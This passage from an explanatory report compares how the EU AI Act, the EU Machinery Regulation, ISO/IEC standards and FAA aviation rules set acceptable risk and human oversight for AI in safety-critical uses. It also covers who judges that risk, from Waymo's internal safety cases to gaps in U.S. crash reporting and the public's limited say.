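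For systems that do qualify, Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The article does not mention cost, unlike the British principle. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance, so the Act allows statistical evidence, but it does not specify the thresholds.

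Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, stay aware of automation bias, and stop the system in a safe state. It sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make the system robust. An independent safety mechanism is therefore one way to comply, not a general requirement.

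Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles were to apply from August 2, 2026, to listed uses such as water supply, and from August 2, 2027, to AI in products covered by EU safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. Companies need to check which dates now apply.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, comes closer to requiring a fixed limit. Control systems with self-evolving behavior must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A maker of robot arms could try to meet the first requirement by training the model, but a separate limit on the arm's movement is much easier to defend. If machine learning with self-evolving behavior performs a safety function, an outside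 body must assess the product. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning once it is installed.

International standards are less settled. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report on AI and functional safety, so it sets no requirements. It sorts AI by how it affects a safety function and by how well existing safety standards can deal with the technology. It discusses both statistical evaluation and protective designs, such as a supervisor that keeps an AI system's behavior within safe limits. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still drafting its successor, TS 22440, which is meant to add requirements that assessors could check systems against.

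American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours. On large aircraft, they also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treated a hallucination as a single failure, a model could not be the only safeguard against a crash, even with perfect test results.

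In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. A fixed model is easier to approve because the version in service is the one the developer tested. The FAA also proposes introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low.

### Who makes the decision?

Under several of these rules, the company that wants to sell or use the system makes the first judgment. For AI in water supply, the AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance, including whether the residual risk is acceptable. Waymo likewise uses an internal safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether a new version poses an unreasonable risk. Waymo says its crash statistics are a check on this process after deployment and don't establish what is safe enough.

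An outside authority needs data to challenge such a judgment. The United States requires companies to report crashes of automated cars but not the miles those cars drive. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough that a person might have reported them, but could not calculate a comparable rate. They recommend mandatory monthly mileage reports for each location.

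The people at risk often have little say in how much risk is acceptable. Cummings argues that when American states allow experimental driverless cars, the public bears much of the risk of testing them. Cyclists cannot opt out of sharing the road with these cars as passengers can opt out of riding in them, and most households have only one water supplier. HSE's limit on risk to the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers because others impose the risk on the public.
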